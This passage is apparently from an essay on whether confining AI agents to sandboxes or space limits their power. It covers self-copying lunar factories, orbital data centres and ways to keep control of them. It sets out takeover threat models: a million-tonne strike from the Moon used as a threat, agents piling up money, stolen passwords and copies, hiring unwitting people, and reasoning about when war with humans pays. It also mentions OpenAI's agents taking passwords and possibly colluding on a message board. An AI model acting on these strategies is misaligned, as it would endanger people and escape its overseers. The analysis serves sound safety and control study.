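That is nearly 48 megatons of TNT, about the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. A billion kilograms is a million tonnes, less than 1 per cent of what the factory that doubles every year would weigh after 20 years. A single rock of that mass would be about 85 metres across.

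Earth's gravity, not the agent, would supply most of the energy. An object needs a speed of about 2.4 kilometres per second to leave the Moon, but Earth's gravity would accelerate it to about 11 kilometres per second by the time it arrived. Since energy depends on the square of speed, it would hit the atmosphere with about 20 times its launch energy. A million tonnes thrown from the Moon would arrive with energy equivalent to about 15 megatons of TNT.

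Freitas and Gilbreath estimate that a seed factory that had grown a thousandfold could generate 12 gigawatts. With perfectly efficient launchers, that is enough power to throw a million tonnes off the Moon in less than three days. The factory might already have launchers, because one product they suggest is lunar soil for construction, which electromagnetic launchers called mass drivers would throw into orbit.

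These figures show how much energy is available, but not how easily an agent could use it. A million tonnes of gravel would mostly burn up high in the atmosphere, so the material would have to arrive in large pieces, which ordinary mass drivers might not be able to throw. People would also have days of warning, although they might be unable to stop the pieces. But an agent with a large industry could work on these problems for years, and threatening to strike might be enough to get what it wanted.

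### Money, passwords, copies and knowledge

A sandbox contains no raw materials, but an agent can still accumulate other resources there, such as money. Suppose an owner gives an agent $10,000 to trade with and leaves it alone for five years. If it earns 5 per cent a month, it will have about $187,000. It could use the money to rent computers, or to hire people over the internet who don't know they are working for a machine.

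A password works from anywhere until someone cancels it, as Hugging Face did with the ones OpenAI's agents took. If nobody notices the theft, a password can stay useful long after the run in which the agent took it. An agent that collects one a week for two years will have about a hundred, and any of them might open a system that holds more passwords.

Copies of an AI model can multiply much faster than factories, because making one may take only minutes. But a copy does nothing without a processor to run on, and advanced models need expensive ones. The number of working copies therefore depends on how much computing power the agent can rent or steal, and both money and passwords would help it do that.

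The owner can freeze a bank account, cancel a password and delete every copy that anyone can find. Knowledge is harder to take back, because people and other agents may already have learned it. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, argue that even if the first AI with human-level general intelligence were inside an impenetrable virtual box, knowledge of how to build others would spread rapidly. Some people would then build their own and release them, so there would be unconfined AI systems even though the first never escaped.

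Peterson and colleagues therefore want to make the world's computers much more secure, so that an AI system, wherever it comes from, can't exploit their flaws. This would reduce the value of most things a software agent could accumulate. They think engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but they doubt that companies will adopt them soon, because trillions of dollars' worth of software is built on insecure foundations.

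### What a factory in space needs from the Earth

The growth calculation is based on a factory that can make every part of itself. Nobody has built one that can do this from raw soil, and factories in space would probably depend on supplies from Earth for a long time.

Engineers call a factory's ability to make everything it needs *closure*. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, earlier studies of manufacturing in space found that 90 to 96 per cent closure was attainable. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent are "vitamin parts", such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

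If 4 per cent of each new factory has to come from the Earth, the first copy needs four tonnes of imports. To keep doubling every year, the factories need about two million tonnes in the twentieth year. If imports were limited to four tonnes a year, growth would be linear instead of exponential. The factories could add only 100 tonnes a year, and would weigh 2,100 tonnes after 20 years instead of 105 million.

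The last few per cent of a factory's materials are also the hardest to obtain locally. Freitas and Gilbreath estimate that a factory could get more than 90 per cent of its materials by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of factory. Getting all of them would take 45 to 2,984 kilograms, depending on how many different elements the machines contained. They conclude that importing the rest may often make more sense.

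Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, reach a different conclusion because they look further ahead. They find that imports grow exponentially along with the industry, so that within a few decades even the computer chips would cost too much to launch. They therefore propose aiming for complete closure, where the industry makes everything it needs. People would land 12 to 41 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years and operate it remotely at first. Each generation of machines would build a more advanced one. People would keep sending chips from Earth until the Moon had its own lithography machines to print the circuits.

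By the end of this process the industry would weigh between 156 and 40,000 tonnes and would need nothing from the Earth. Dependence on the Earth makes space industry controllable, but it also costs money, so the owners would want to eliminate it. They could therefore lose this form of control by cutting costs, even if no agent were misaligned.

Growth could still be much slower than yearly doubling. Metzger and colleagues note that commercial 3D printers at the time made only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms of parts an hour. At that speed, each generation might take up to ten years to build the next. In their model, having solar power for 40 per cent of the month instead of 70 makes the final industry more than ten times smaller. These estimates are poor predictions because changing a single assumption changes them so much, but they give no reason to rule out fast growth.

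People would probably see the factories spreading. A thousand seeds would cover about 12 square kilometres and a million about 12,000, and a satellite around the Moon could easily photograph even the smaller area. This gives people time to act, provided they have decided in advance how much growth to allow. Otherwise each doubling will look like commercial success, and the owner will have more to lose each year by stopping the growth.

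### Orbital data centres in late 2026

Data centres in orbit are the part of this vision that companies are pursuing. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, as The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre satellites* reports. Heffernan (2026), in *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, an article on a trading-news site, says the constellation, called Starmind, could carry 175 gigawatts of computing, or about 175 kilowatts per satellite.

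Very little of this exists yet. The Straits Times reports that the start-up Starcloud ran an advanced processor on a satellite in late 2025, and that Google did the same in October 2026. Elon Musk has promised SpaceX's first launch for the fourth quarter of 2027, but *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (UA.News, 2026) says it could come in the third. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, has applied to launch up to 51,600 satellites.

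All of these projects depend on people on Earth, who make the processors and solar panels, launch them, and supply the tasks and the money. Saxena (2026), in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, describes how fragile the supply of launches is. A Vulcan rocket failed on 15 November, destroying 40 Amazon satellites, and the Vulcan fleet could stay grounded for months. SpaceX's Falcon 9, another important rocket, had also stopped flying from Florida for at least six weeks.

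Cooling adds to what rockets must carry, because a machine in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. Saxena cites an estimate of about 13,000 square feet of panels for each megawatt of computing. At that rate, 175 gigawatts would need more than 200 square kilometres of panels. Rick Ward, the founder of a company that builds small computers for satellites, told Saxena that computing costs far more in orbit than on the ground, but that hardware with few moving parts can run for decades.

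Forethought's less optimistic model implies that if launches stopped, an orbital data centre would have only 39 per cent of its computing capacity left after ten years. An agent that seized a constellation would therefore have a shrinking stock of machines, unlike one that controlled a self-copying factory. In the meantime, it could still collect money, passwords and knowledge through its radio links, as it could in a data centre on the ground.

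### Would an AI prefer to leave?

The hope that AI systems would rather expand into space than fight people for the Earth rests partly on the claim that space has far more energy and room. Freitas and Gilbreath similarly write that self-copying factories on the Earth could compete with people for living space and energy, or smother them in waste, while factories on the Moon or in orbit would have no established human population to compete with.

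The claim about energy is right. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that wanted energy would find nearly all of it elsewhere. The claim does not hold as well for material, because the Earth is the heaviest rocky body in the solar system and all the asteroids in the main belt together weigh less than a thousandth as much.

The usual reply is that an AI could expand into space and mine the Earth at the same time, and that it would probably start with the Earth because the materials here are the nearest. The Earth also has the chip factories, power stations and launch sites that an AI would need in order to leave.

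This reply is convincing for an AI that starts on Earth, but weaker for one whose first factories are on the Moon. The Moon's soil is then closer, and lifting a kilogram off Earth takes about 20 times as much energy as lifting one off the Moon. Putting AI systems in space from the beginning may therefore do some good by giving them fewer reasons to want what people have.

But growth also makes the Earth easier to take. Suppose an AI values the Earth's resources at 10 units and expects to lose 50 in a war with people, so it leaves them alone. After 20 years of growth, it might expect to lose only 1, and it would then gain 9 by fighting, even if the Earth's resources had become a tiny part of its wealth. This assumes the AI always wants more. One with limited wants might be satisfied before then.

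An AI could also harm people even if it had no use for anything on Earth. If the solar collectors that Armstrong and Sandberg describe completely surrounded the Sun at Mercury's distance, they would block the sunlight that now reaches Earth. The AI would lose only about one two-billionth of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth, but it would have to care about people at least a little to do so.

### Limits that could restore the premise

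Confining an agent to an empty place could still limit the harm it can do if the agent can't keep or expand what it gains there. One way to ensure this is to make its factories depend on a part that only people can supply and that wears out. Without new supplies, the agent couldn't build more factories, and its existing ones would stop working. Computer chips are a good candidate because they are hard to make and eventually fail.

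Freitas and Gilbreath consider a "mule" factory, which can make goods but lacks some software or process it needs to copy itself. They expect a black market in kits that restore the missing ability, and they doubt that any government or company could stop the technology from spreading for long. A capable agent might not need a kit, since it could try to work out the missing software itself. Withholding a physical part that takes a large industry to make would be safer than withholding a program.

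The owner could also cap the size of the stock. The NASA factory was meant to stop growing at a set adult size. A cap on the machines' weight is not enough, because a small factory can throw a large amount of soil, so the cap would have to cover power and launchers too. Inspectors would also need to visit often. If the factories double every year, an agent that ignores the cap just after an inspection can have twice the permitted amount a year later, and about a thousand times the permitted amount after ten years.

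Expiry dates on an agent's resources are easiest to enforce in software. An operator can issue passwords that stop working after an hour, take back unspent money at the end of each run, and wipe the sandbox before the next one. These steps prevent the agent from accumulating most resources, but they also delete notes that would have made it more useful, and they can't recover information that has already left the sandbox. In space, switching off an agent leaves its factories behind. Someone has to dismantle them or take responsibility for them, since another agent or a hostile government could use them just as well.

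The FCC's authorisation caps SpaceX at one million satellites and ends in 2040. But according to UA.News, it also requires the company to have at least 100,000 satellites in orbit by November 2035 and 500,000 by November 2038. The regulator wrote these conditions for a company with launch sites, bank accounts and managers on Earth, all of which it can lose if it breaks the rules. An agent with a self-sufficient factory on an asteroid would have nothing a court could take away.

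Peterson and colleagues suggest gradually distributing tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space, so that people still have wealth if their work loses its economic value. These rights would give people a legal claim to what agents gather there, but someone would still have to enforce them.

Enforcement gets harder with distance. Metzger and colleagues think people on Earth can operate robots on the Moon despite a delay of about 2.5 seconds, but not in the asteroid belt, where the robots would have to run themselves. The agents that need the most autonomy are therefore the hardest to reach. If a ship took three years to arrive after someone noticed a breach, factories that doubled in size every year would by then be eight times as large.

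Machines on the site could respond faster. Peterson and colleagues describe a network of automated watchers to guard against nanotechnology attacks. The watchers also monitor one another and act immediately against any that malfunction. A similar network could guard factories in space, but the watchers might have to be capable agents themselves, and they would spend as many years in the same empty place as the agents they watched. Given how OpenAI's agents used their message board, an owner couldn't assume that the watchers would stay independent.

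People on Earth can enforce a limit most reliably by refusing to send something the factories can't run without. In the plan by Metzger and colleagues, people on Earth lose that power in the fifth generation of machines, when the factories on the Moon begin to make their own chips.
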